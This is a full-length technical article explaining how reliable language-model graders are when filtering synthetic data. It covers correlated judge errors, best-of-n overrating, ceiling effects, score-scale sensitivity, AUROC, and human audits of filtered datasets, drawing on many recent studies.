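Researchers who study entrance exams usually apply the formula in the other direction, using Thorndike's version to estimate the correlation for all applicants from the correlation among those admitted. They do this because a medical school knows how its admitted students performed but not how the rejected applicants would have done, as Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*. The formula assumes that quality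 rises in a straight line with the score and varies equally around that line at every score. A pile of scores at the maximum breaks these assumptions, so 0.53 is an illustration, not a forecast for any real filter. If every example that passes has the same score, u is zero and the scores cannot rank the examples.

A low correlation among the examples that passed means that the scores barely separate them, but the filter may still have removed most of the bad examples. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people it let in. An exam can rank them badly and still have kept out most of the unsuitable applicants.

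Correlations can also shrink without any filtering. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores across the answers to 5,000 prompts, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the higher correlation arose because some prompts got better answers than others. The grader is therefore likely to be less reliable for choosing between several answers to one instruction than its overall correlation suggests.

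### Grading the same examples again

Suppose the 7,800 examples that passed go through a second filter with the same rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's. It passes 30% of the 600 bad examples, or 180, and 90% of the 7,200 good ones, or 6,480. The residual error rate falls from 7.7% to 2.7%. The odds that a passing example is bad fall by another factor of three, from 1:12 to 1:36.

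Independence means that a bad example that passed the first filter is no more likely than other bad examples to pass the second. If the same grader repeats its mistakes, all 600 bad examples pass again, along with the 7,200 good ones, and the share of passing examples that are bad stays at 7.7%.

Real graders are somewhere in between, since part of their error is random and part is persistent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two responses was better, for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its own most common one. Repetition reduces this kind of error. If a developer averages the scores from k runs, the variance of the grader's error is:

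persistent variance + random variance / k

More runs shrink only the second term. Yagubyan found that a model needed 11 runs, on average, for its majority verdict to match its 50-run verdict with 95% probability. But the 50-run verdict can be wrong. Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased number". *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that some graders were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs but strongly favoured a response because of its position in the prompt. A grader that gave every example full marks would also be perfectly consistent.

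Using a different model as the second grader helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. In the cases where Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent.

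In the worked example, a second grader that passed 96% of the 600 remaining bad examples would remove only 24. If it also rejected 10% of the good examples, the residual error rate would rise slightly, to 8.2%. This calculation is pessimistic, because errors that one grader makes with high confidence are probably the ones that others are most likely to share.

Larger panels of graders have the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, on choosing the better of two responses. They estimated the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of evidence:

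effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors]

Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

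The effective number describes how much evidence the votes contain but does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six stronger ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

Some errors remain even with a very large panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38, 8 and 4 items in three datasets on which all 32 models disagreed with the human label. Far fewer than one would be expected if the models' errors were independent. Hard items or wrong human labels could explain some of this, so it does not prove that the models share a particular blind spot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that when two models both answered a benchmark question wrongly, they gave the same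 wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if both models were generally accurate.

### Choosing the best of many

Some pipelines generate several responses to an instruction and keep the one with the highest score. A response can come first because it is good or because the grader happened to overrate it, and the more candidates there are, the more room there is for luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect, assuming that quality and error are both normally distributed:

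average overrating of the winner = (1 − h) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and h is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. The last term, κ, is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws lies above the mean. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and half of their variance comes from real differences in quality. The highest-scoring of four candidates is then overrated by about 5 points on average, and the highest-scoring of sixteen by about 9. Choosing the top scorer is still worthwhile, because its true quality is also about 5 or 9 points above the average candidate's, or half its lead in score.

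Hu and Tang tested this on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on a set of questions. The noise came from the small number of questions, not from a grader, but the formula applies to any noisy score. With 16 questions, the first rewrites that the models adopted were overrated by 9.1 points on average, close to the predicted 9.0, although the prediction was several points off in individual settings. After many rounds with the same 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

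Selecting by threshold has the same effect, but milder. If scores have a correlation of 0.8 with quality, the top fifth of a batch scores 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on average, but its true quality averages only 1.1 standard deviations above. Averaging several grading runs before selecting reduces random error but not persistent error, such as a grader's preference for confident prose. Generating more candidates makes that preference more likely to determine which one is selected.

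### When a top score is strong evidence

Top scores can still be informative. Suppose only 5% of 10,000 examples are bad, and the filter catches 95% of them while rejecting 10% of the good ones. It passes 25 bad examples and 8,550 good ones, so about 0.3% of the top-scored examples are bad. For most purposes, a developer could trust a top-scored example.

A high catch rate can be enough even if the generator makes many mistakes. For *VisionFoundry* (2026), a pipeline that makes synthetic images for training vision models, people checked 140 candidates against the verifier's decisions. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

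| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99 | 10 | 109 |
| Wrong | 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 140 |

About 22% of the candidates were wrong, slightly more than in the worked example, but the verifier caught 30 of the 31 wrong ones, so only one of the 100 that passed was wrong. With a sample this small, the true error rate among candidates that pass could plausibly be as high as 5%. That is still far below 22%, so the low error rate is clearly due mostly to the verifier.

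A dataset can also be clean because the generator makes few errors, even if the grader removes few of them. If only 2% of a generator's examples are bad and the grader gives every example a top score, 98% of the top-scored examples are good, the same share as before filtering.

### What a developer has to measure

The share of examples that passed, 78% in the worked example, does not settle how many of them are bad. Very different filters produce the same figure:

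| Bad examples before filtering | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Share that passes | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 18.4% | 78% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 78% | 7.7% |
| 40% | 50% | 3.3% | 78% | 25.6% |

More elaborate statistics do not solve the problem if they use only the grader's own verdicts. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten points each. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct marks. A standard measure of a test's internal consistency was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect grader would have scored almost the same. In simulations that fixed the grader's error rate, the measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

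Comparing the model's marks with the correct ones showed that it erred mostly by accepting points that were missing from an answer. It accepted 10.4% of missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. It was right about 95% of the time overall, but because nearly half of the points were missing, roughly 8% of the points it accepted were not in the answer.

A developer has to draw the audit sample before filtering to estimate the share of bad examples and the filter's catch rate and false rejection rate. A sample of only the examples that passed is enough to estimate the residual error rate of that dataset, but not to predict how the same grader would perform with a weaker generator or a harder subject. The relevant measure for a second round of grading is how often the second grader passes bad examples that the first one passed.

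Another language-model grader is a poor choice for the audit. When Rao, Yu and colleagues had two language models recheck the solutions that needed the most attempts, the models flagged 24.4% and 12.6% of them as faulty, while the human experts had found faults in 49%.

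## Where graders put their scores

Graders often score a large share of examples at or near the maximum. When so many scores fall there that the scale no longer separates better examples from worse ones, statisticians call it a ceiling effect. This may happen because the data is good, because the grader misses flaws, or because of selection, which accounts for much of the largest recent example.

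### The best of 24 responses

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Apertus 1.5, a family of open language models from Swiss research institutions. One stage used 245,898 preference pairs, each made up of an instruction, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" response. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to write the chosen response and less likely to write the rejected one. This differs from fine-tuning on instruction data, but the grading works in much the same way.

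Twenty-four models, from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, answered every instruction. The grader, Qwen3-235B, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, with a separate call for each. The grader could write only a single digit, but the team calculated each score as the average of the five possible digits, weighted by the probability the grader assigned to each. For example, if the grader put 90% on a 5 and 10% on a 4, the score was 4.9. A response's final score was the mean of its four scores. The highest-scoring response to each instruction became the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

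| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 4.897 | 1.132 |
| Median score | 4.998 | 1.003 |
| Share from 4.9 to 5.0 | 86.5% | 0.1% |
| Share below 2 | 0.2% | 96.7% |

Much of this ceiling effect comes from taking the best of 24 responses. Suppose each response had an independent 8% chance of scoring 4.9 or more. The best of 24 would then reach 4.9 for 1 − 0.92²⁴, or about 86.5%, of instructions, even though 92% of all responses scored lower. This is only an illustration, because real responses are not independent: an easy instruction raises all 24 scores. But scores in the full pool clearly did not cluster near the maximum, since the 24 models' averages ranged from 1.60 to 4.69, with a mean of about 3.56.

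Selection does not fully explain the high scores, because five of the models averaged more than 4.5 across all their responses. The grader was probably also more generous than its instructions allowed. On the helpfulness scale, an accurate and useful response earns a 3, and a 5 requires "profound insights". A response that averages 4.9 on the four criteria must score at least 4.6 for helpfulness, but the models' tasks included school-level mathematics problems and requests that a model should refuse, which leave little room for profound insights.

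Scores on the four criteria were also closely correlated, with every pairwise correlation between 0.84 and 0.92 across 6.2 million graded responses. A response that scored well on one criterion usually scored well on the others, so the criteria did not work as four separate checks. The grader was also one of the 24 models and wrote 21.6% of the chosen responses. Xu and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it favored its own responses.

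For a later stage of training, the team wanted a cheaper grader and compared three Qwen models on helpfulness alone. They used three benchmarks where the better response was already known from human judgments or reference answers. The table shows the percentage of cases where each grader ranked the better response first, averaged over each benchmark's categories.

| Grader | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
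|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.5 | 76.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 79.1 | 65.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 84.0 | 76.5 | 83.3 |

The team chose Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest of the three graders. On RM-Bench, its largest lead over Qwen3-235B was on the hard cases (80.9% to 67.9%), which test whether a grader can put substance before style. But Qwen3-235B, which is older and larger, was slightly better on the factuality questions in RewardBench 2 (80.4% to 77.9%).

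These results concern ranking, while a filter with a threshold also depends on the scores themselves. A grader that gives the better response 5.0 and the worse one 4.95 ranks them correctly, but a threshold of 4 would keep both. The comparison does not show how often each grader gives top scores, or how many bad responses receive them.

### The same solutions, different graders

For *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a pool of solutions in which half were wrong, so good data cannot explain the crowding of scores there. For each of 70 research-level mathematics problems, the pool contained one solution by the expert who set the problem and nine by language models, four of them correct and five wrong. People had checked both the final answers and the reasoning.

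Four graders scored the solutions from 1 to 10, with 10 reserved for completely correct and rigorous solutions. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models gave scores across much of the scale. Two Qwen models gave scores concentrated near 10, especially the larger one, which is the same size and from the same family as the Apertus grader. Since all four scored the same solutions, the difference must come from the graders.

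Both Qwen models gave wrong solutions scores above the average for that problem 53% of the time. This can happen when most scores are near 10 and a few are very low. The low scores pull the average down, so most solutions score above it, whether they are right or wrong.

A grader could use the whole scale and still be unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two with widely spread scores, gave the experts' correct solutions above-average scores only 44% of the time. Son and colleagues suggest that graders reward length and conventional formatting, while experts often write tersely. The graders were also worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones on problems they could rarely solve themselves.

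The group then tried two other prompts with the GPT-OSS models, asking for a score from 0 to 7 in one and whether the solution was correct in the other. The scores changed, but the order of the solutions hardly did, with rank correlations above 0.9 between every pair of prompts. The group did not report this test for the Qwen models, whose crowded scores might respond differently to a change of prompt.

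### How the number scale moves the scores

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the two ends of the scale and kept the answers, criteria and grader the same. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions and tasks from six benchmarks, then graded its answers for correctness, completeness and quality. Because it was grading its own work, self-preference may have raised the scores.

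On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 78.9% of the answers. On a scale of 6 to 7, the share was almost the same, at 77.9%. But on a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, the most common score was 7.0, which GPT-5-mini gave to 58.5% of the answers. It seems to have chosen the round number over the actual maximum. On a scale of 0.74 to 8.74, the maximum was the most common score, but only 25.6% of the answers received it. Developers are unlikely to use such scales, but these results show that the share of full marks can fall from about four in five to one in four with the same answers and grader.

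More ordinary scales changed the average less. The table converts all scores to a range of 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 97.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 88.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 86.5 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 85.1 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 79.4 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.2 | 81.4 | 82.5 | 77.2 |
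| GPQA (expert-level science) | 77.5 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 73.8 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 70.7 | 69.7 | 71.0 | 67.8 |

Scores for individual answers changed more than the averages did. Across the twelve alternative scales in the main experiment, 14.2% of converted scores differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the scale of 0 to 5, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. A developer who switches from a scale of 0 to 5 to one of 0 to 100 therefore cannot rely on multiplying the threshold by 20 to keep the same examples.

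The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. On the scale of 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 72.4% of the MATH-500 answers when the prompt listed the permitted scores, and to 95.4% when the prompt instead told it to give the maximum to any fully correct answer.

The scale had less effect on comparisons between models. GPT-5-mini also graded answers from eight models on two of the benchmarks, and the models ranked in the same order on all six scales the group tried. Changing the scale could still change which examples clear a threshold.

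### How well scores separate right from wrong

Kim and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well graders distinguish right from wrong answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose a grader gives three correct answers 5, 5 and 4, and two wrong answers 5 and 2. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer scores higher in three pairs, ties in two and scores lower in one. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (3 + 1)/6, or about 0.67. A grader that gave every answer a 5 would have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and one that scored every correct answer above every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1.

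If a filter only passes or rejects, its AUROC is the average of its catch rate and the share of good examples it passes. The filter in the previous section's worked example caught 70% of bad examples and passed 90% of good ones, so its AUROC is 0.80. The more lenient filter, which caught 60% and passed every good example, has the same AUROC, but its residual error rate was 9.1%, compared with 7.7% for the first filter. AUROC is a better guide than an average score, but it does not replace the catch rate at the threshold a developer will use.

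Kim and colleagues calculated AUROC for 17 graders on GPT-5-mini's answers to GPQA and AIME, where each question has a known correct answer. The table shows six of them. The last column is the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Grader | AUROC | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 75.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 69.3 |
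| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.841 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 11.2 |

Llama-3.1-70B had a much smaller score gap than Qwen3-32B but a higher AUROC. Scores that are close together can still be in roughly the right order, and a developer could use them by setting the threshold within their narrow range. A threshold chosen in advance, such as 4 out of 5, could easily fall outside that range and pass or reject nearly everything.

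The paper does not report how many wrong answers received the maximum score, but the AUROC limits how many there could be. A correct answer can at best tie with a wrong answer that has the maximum score, and AUROC counts a tie as half. The share of wrong answers at the maximum therefore cannot exceed 2 × (1 − AUROC). This limit is about 17% for GPT-5-mini and about 13% for GPT-5.4. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 61%, which is too high to be very informative.

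The prompt gave these graders the correct answer wherever one was available, so much of the task was to compare two answers. A developer who filters synthetic data usually lacks this advantage because there is no answer key.

Son and colleagues' graders had no answer key, and their problems were much harder. Their AUROCs were between 0.66 and 0.71. The large Qwen model, whose scores crowded near 10, reached 0.695, and the smaller GPT-OSS model, whose scores were spread out, reached 0.690. Crowding seems to have hurt the Qwen model little in this comparison. But the group graded every solution 64 times and averaged the results, which can separate a solution that nearly always gets a 10 from one that sometimes gets an 8. Most filters use a single grading, in which these two solutions would often get the same score.

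### When scores stop ranking models

In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) at the software company ServiceNow had a problem with crowded scores when they used a language-model grader to choose a model for summarising documents. On 445 contracts, eight models' average scores for avoiding invented statements had a range of only 0.00225 on a scale of 0 to 1. Completeness scores varied the most, with a range of 0.182.

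The same thing happened on about 16,000 public scientific papers, government reports and patents. On a scale of 1 to 10, all five models averaged at least 9.97 for avoiding invented statements in each collection. Their overall scores differed by at most 0.41 within any collection. GPT-4's reasonableness scores for the models in the *HoneyBee* experiment had a similarly narrow range.

The scores may well have been right, since a capable model given the document may rarely invent anything. But the scores gave the group almost no basis for choosing a model.

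The group then gave the models a harder task, summarising several related documents in 100 words. Overall scores fell from between 9.1 and 9.4 to between 4.2 and 6.8, and scores for avoiding invented statements fell by about five points on average. The grader could evidently use the lower part of the scale.

According to Fahimi and colleagues, however, the grader was comparing a very short summary with a much longer reference text and treating omissions as fabrications, and the models had not started to invent things. The scores now separated the models, but partly for the wrong reasons, since the model that broke the 100-word limit most often received the highest overall score.

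To solve this, the group listed the main facts, questions and details in each document and measured how many of them a summary preserved. On the contracts, these measures differed between models by 0.32 to 0.48, far more than the grader's original scores did. The group had no independent evidence of which summaries people preferred, so it is unknown whether the wider spread produces a better ranking.

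### Good data or an insensitive grader?

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) provides the best evidence that scores near the maximum can reflect good data. Its main experiment covered 27 languages, and most of the texts scored were human-written translations, summaries and answers that benchmarks treat as correct. The graders should have given these high scores, and mostly did. Three of the graders then scored real language-model outputs from a benchmark of African languages. The table shows the results for translation and summarisation on a scale of 1 to 5.

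| Grader | Mean, references | Mean, model outputs | Standard deviation, references | Standard deviation, model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 4.31 | 3.32 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.42 | 3.35 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Aya 32B | 4.35 | 3.68 | 0.68 | 1.41 |

All three graders gave the model outputs lower and more varied scores. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the references caused the crowding and that the graders could discriminate. This is the natural reading, since a grader that gave high scores to everything would not have scored the model outputs lower.

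The comparison has some weaknesses. The two sets differed in their languages and source texts as well as in quality. The published translation prompts also include a reference translation, so when the text under review was itself the reference, the grader seems to have been comparing the text with itself. A wider spread also does not show that the scores were accurate. On a separate set of translations into African languages that people had rated, the graders' scores had rank correlations of only 0.22 to 0.46 with the human ratings.

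Graders can also give good data low scores. With the simplest prompt, a fourth grading model, Gemma 27B, gave the reference answers an average of only 2.29 out of 5. With other prompts, its scores were similar to those of the other graders.

Graders can also be harsher than people. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models with human raters on seven sets of texts scored on graded levels. On six of the sets, all three models gave lower scores on average than the raters did. On one set of essays by English learners, the models matched the human score exactly 14% to 30% of the time, while an individual rater matched the other raters' average, rounded to the nearest level, 51% of the time. On all seven sets, the models agreed with one another more than with the human scores, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a score is right.

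Agreement statistics become hard to interpret when scores cluster in a narrow range. On one of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets, a program that gave the same scores to every text matched the human scores exactly in 60% of cases, more often than any of the three language models did. By contrast, in Mehrabi and colleagues' study, Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, fell towards zero on the reference texts even though the graders mostly gave the same scores.

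Mixing known bad examples into the batch shows whether scores near the maximum come from good data or an insensitive grader. If the data is good and the grader is sensitive, the bad examples will score low while the rest stay near the maximum. An insensitive grader will score the bad examples near the maximum too.

The result also limits the share of bad examples in the batch. Suppose 90% of a batch gets the top score, but only 5% of the known bad examples do. Then 95% of the bad examples in the batch should miss the top score. Since only 10% of the whole batch missed it, at most 0.10/0.95, or about 10.5%, of the batch can be bad. The table compares this with a grader that gives the top score to 80% of the known bad examples.

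| | Sensitive grader | Insensitive grader |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the batch with the top score | 90% | 90% |
| Known bad examples with the top score | 5% | 80% |
| Most of the batch that could be bad | 10.5% | 50% |
| Most of the top-scored examples that could be bad | 0.6% | 44% |

A developer who looked only at the batch would see the same scores in both cases. (The figures are invented, and they ignore sampling error.)

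The calculation works only if the known bad examples resemble the generator's real mistakes. A grader may catch a nonsensical answer and still miss a plausible false date, so catching crude errors is only weak evidence that it will catch subtle ones. Failing to catch crude errors is much stronger evidence that it will miss subtle ones, which are presumably harder to catch.

If a pipeline keeps the best of several responses, as Apertus did, the test also has to include that step, because bad responses that the grader overrates are more likely to be selected. For example, people could check a sample of the selected responses. Xu and colleagues have published the preference pairs and the pool of graded responses, so other researchers could check how many of the responses that scored at least 4.9 are wrong.

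## Human checks: what filters catch and what they let through

Several groups have had people label examples that a filter had already judged. The checks that cover both accepted and rejected examples use small samples, and most concern test questions, where a bad item distorts the results of everyone who uses the test.

### A filter that kept only full marks

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, wanted to test how well a model had absorbed two IBM technical manuals. Some of their synthetic test questions were vague or made no sense without the manual. To filter these out, they had Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, score each question and answer from 1 to 10, awarding points for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness. They kept only pairs that scored 10, which removed 827 of 2,694, or 31%. The question in one discarded pair was about the status, memory and processor use of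 a piece of software, and the answer gave the status as "Completed" and the other two as "Not specified".

Experts labelled 100 of the pairs and found 24 ill-formed, meaning the question or answer was vague, incomplete or dependent on missing context. The filter had removed 17 of these (about 71%), so the other seven had received full marks.

The paper does not report how many of the 76 well-formed pairs the filter removed. If it removed none, the residual error rate was 7 of 83, or 8.4%. If it removed the same share of the sample as of each manual's full set, it kept about 71 pairs, and the rate was about 10%. Either rate is much lower than the 24% before filtering, but roughly one perfect score in ten still went to a faulty pair. Because the sample had only 24 ill-formed pairs, the true catch rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 51% to 85%.

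These figures don't measure how many answers were false. The experts looked for ill-formed pairs, and the filter's prompt contained the question and answer but not the manual. A clear, complete pair with a wrong fact could pass both the experts and the filter.

### An easier job for the filter

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report a much better result in *DomainCQA*. They built a benchmark of questions about charts from astronomy papers. Claude 3.5 wrote the questions and answers, and GPT-4o then removed questions that a reader could answer without the chart or, for the advanced questions, without any knowledge of astronomy.

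People applied the same criteria to 200 of the advanced pairs and would have removed 14. GPT-4o removed 13 of those 14 (93%), along with six of the 186 good pairs (3%). Of the 181 pairs it kept, one was bad (0.6%). Given the sample size, the true share of bad pairs among those kept could be as high as 3%.

But the filter checked what kind of question each pair contained, and its prompt did not include the answer. In a separate evaluation, experts rated advanced astronomy pairs as correct (1), incorrect (−1) or impossible to determine (0), and the average was 0.76. This means 12% to 24% of the pairs were not rated correct, depending on the mix of zeros and minus ones. Some of these pairs may not have gone through the filter, but GPT-4o's low error rate clearly does not extend to the answers.

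Lu and colleagues had eight astronomers review all 1,690 pairs in the benchmark, which took more than 160 hours. They also used the pipeline to make 86,681 training pairs, which experts did not review.

### The price of strictness

In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) made test questions for systems that search financial, legal and patent documents. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, filtered the data at two stages. It first judged whether each fact taken from a document was complete, useful and factual. Later it judged the questions written from those facts on five criteria, such as whether a question gave away its own answer, and any question that failed even one criterion was rejected.

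Eight researchers checked 240 items from each stage, half of which the filter had passed. Among the 120 passed items in each stage, they found 8 bad facts (6.7%) and 12 bad questions (10%). Among the 120 rejected items in each stage, 51 facts and 59 questions were good, so nearly half of the rejections were mistakes. Cho and Lee accept this because a flawed question damages a benchmark more than losing a good one does.

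They also describe the 20 missed errors as 4.2% of all 480 items. Benchmark users see only the 240 items that passed, and the missed errors make up 8.3% of those.

The published catch rates, 89.6% for facts and 83.6% for questions, depend on the sample's even split between passed and rejected items. Suppose the filter passes 800 of every 1,000 questions. At the measured rates, 80 of the passed questions and about 102 of the 200 rejected ones would be bad, so the filter would catch only 56% of the bad questions. If it passes 200 of every 1,000, the catch rate is 95%. The residual error rate is 10% in both cases because it is calculated only from the questions that passed.

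### A better generator and the errors it leaves

In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) at the UK Health Security Agency turned government health guidance into multiple-choice test questions. They used a Llama model to find faulty questions, and first tested it on questions from an early version of their generator. Two experts labelled 150 of these and agreed on only 81%, so a panel settled the rest.

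On the early questions, the filter would have cut the error rate from about 16% to about 8%, but it flagged 44% of the questions. These figures imply that it caught about 72% of the questions with errors and wrongly flagged about 39% of those without.

After the group switched to a better generator and prompt, the filter flagged only 1,226 of 15,666 questions. Experts reviewed 800 questions from the finished benchmark and judged 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, with a confidence interval of 4.1% to 7.3%.

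If 5.5% of the 14,440 questions that passed were bad, about 794 bad questions got through. Even if all 1,226 flagged questions were bad, the filter caught only 61% of the roughly 2,020 bad questions. That is lower than the 72% on the early questions, probably because the better generator made fewer obvious mistakes and left the filter with harder ones. The comparison is rough, though, because the reviewers used different labelling rules in the two rounds.

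The table sets these checks side by side. All of them concern test data.

| Filter | Examples checked | Bad before filtering | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhushan and colleagues | 100 | 24% | 71% | About 16% | About 10% |
| Lu and colleagues | 200 | 7% | 93% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Cho and Lee, facts | 240 | Unknown | Depends on share passed | Depends on share passed | 6.7% |
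| Cho and Lee, questions | 240 | Unknown | Depends on share passed | Depends on share passed | 10% |
| Harris and colleagues, early questions | Up to 150 | About 16% | About 72% | About 39% | About 8% |

### Audits of training data

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coder*, made about 200,000 synthetic programming tasks to train a family of models called X-Coder. Their pipeline ran the solutions as programs, which should be more reliable than asking a grader for a score. But a newly invented task has no official answer to compare a program's output with, so the group had to produce one:

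1. Two language models wrote several solutions to each task, and a model also produced test inputs.
2. The pipeline ran every solution on every input and treated the most common output as correct.
3. It selected the solution that matched those outputs best, then confirmed the choice on tests it had held back.
4. GPT-5 attempted each task, and the group discarded the 36.9% of tasks on which it passed no tests.

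The group then checked 150 random tasks from the training set by hand. The selected solution was wrong in 19 of them (12.7%), though with a sample of this size the true share could be from 8% to 19%. The task itself was poorly defined in 10% of the tasks checked.

Expected test outputs were also wrong in 12.7% of the tasks. In 94% of those errors, the task asked for a function without saying how the program should read its input or print its result, and the tests expected an empty output. Presumably all the solutions printed nothing, so the vote was unanimous. Wu and colleagues added a simple rule to detect this before building the final training set. They don't break down the causes of the wrong solutions, so the rule may leave many of those in place.

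A second check supports the audit. The group used the same method, with eight candidates per task, to choose solutions to 500 existing programming tasks with trusted tests. The chosen solutions failed 7.85% of the individual tests, which the group reports as its error rate. In 15% of the tasks, the chosen solution failed at least one test.

In *Dual Optimal*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited their training dataset, PersonaKnob, which pairs a good response with several worse ones, each meant to fall short on exactly one trait, such as empathy. GPT-4.1-nano checked every example, and four graduate students reviewed those that passed. Another student and a language model, GLM-5-Turbo, then independently audited a random sample of the accepted examples.

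| Fault | Found by the student | Found by GLM-5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is unrealistic or contradicts itself | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| The good response distorts the scenario | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| A worse response makes a poor contrast | 4.9% | 8.8% |

The student's rates add up to 10.8%, which the paper gives as an upper bound on the share of examples with at least one fault. If the faults overlapped as much as possible, that share would be 4.9%. Both figures ignore sampling error, and the paper does not give the sample size. GLM-5-Turbo's rates add up to 21.8%. Wang, Huang and colleagues trust the student's figures because GLM-5-Turbo reported more faults on every criterion. That shows the model was stricter, but not which of the two was right.

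In the earlier human review, the four students rejected 8.8% of the 1,700 examples that GPT-4.1-nano had passed. The later audit found more faults in the examples they kept, which brings the faulty share of what the model passed to between 13% and 19%. If the students rejected only faulty examples, they caught between half and two thirds of the faults and missed the rest.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

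Human labels are expensive, and some groups compare their grader with a second model instead. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training data that teaches AI agents to delegate work while giving other agents access only to the files and tools they need. GLM-5.2 produced 4,413 records of attempted tasks and, in a separate role, judged them, passing 2,871. In a random sample of 100 records drawn before filtering, GPT-6 Sol agreed with GLM-5.2's overall verdict on 91.

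When two graders disagree about whether a record passes, exactly one of them is right, so the nine disagreements mean that the two models' average accuracy is at most 95.5%. The disagreements don't give a useful lower limit, because both models can be wrong about a record on which they agree.

Suppose both models accept 60 of the 100 records and both reject 31. If one of the 60 is bad, 98% of the jointly accepted records are good. If 12 are bad because both models miss the same kind of mistake, 80% are good. The models agree on 91% of the records in either case, so their agreement doesn't measure the quality of the records they accept. The comparison does show that replacing GLM-5.2 with GPT-6 Sol would have changed fairly few decisions.

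Models often share errors, even when they come from different companies, and the problem can be worse within one family. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes of repeated Qwen3 graders. By the formula for the effective number of judges, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much evidence as 1.04 independent ones. The correlations for MiniMax models were around 0.7, so five votes are worth about 1.3 independent ones.

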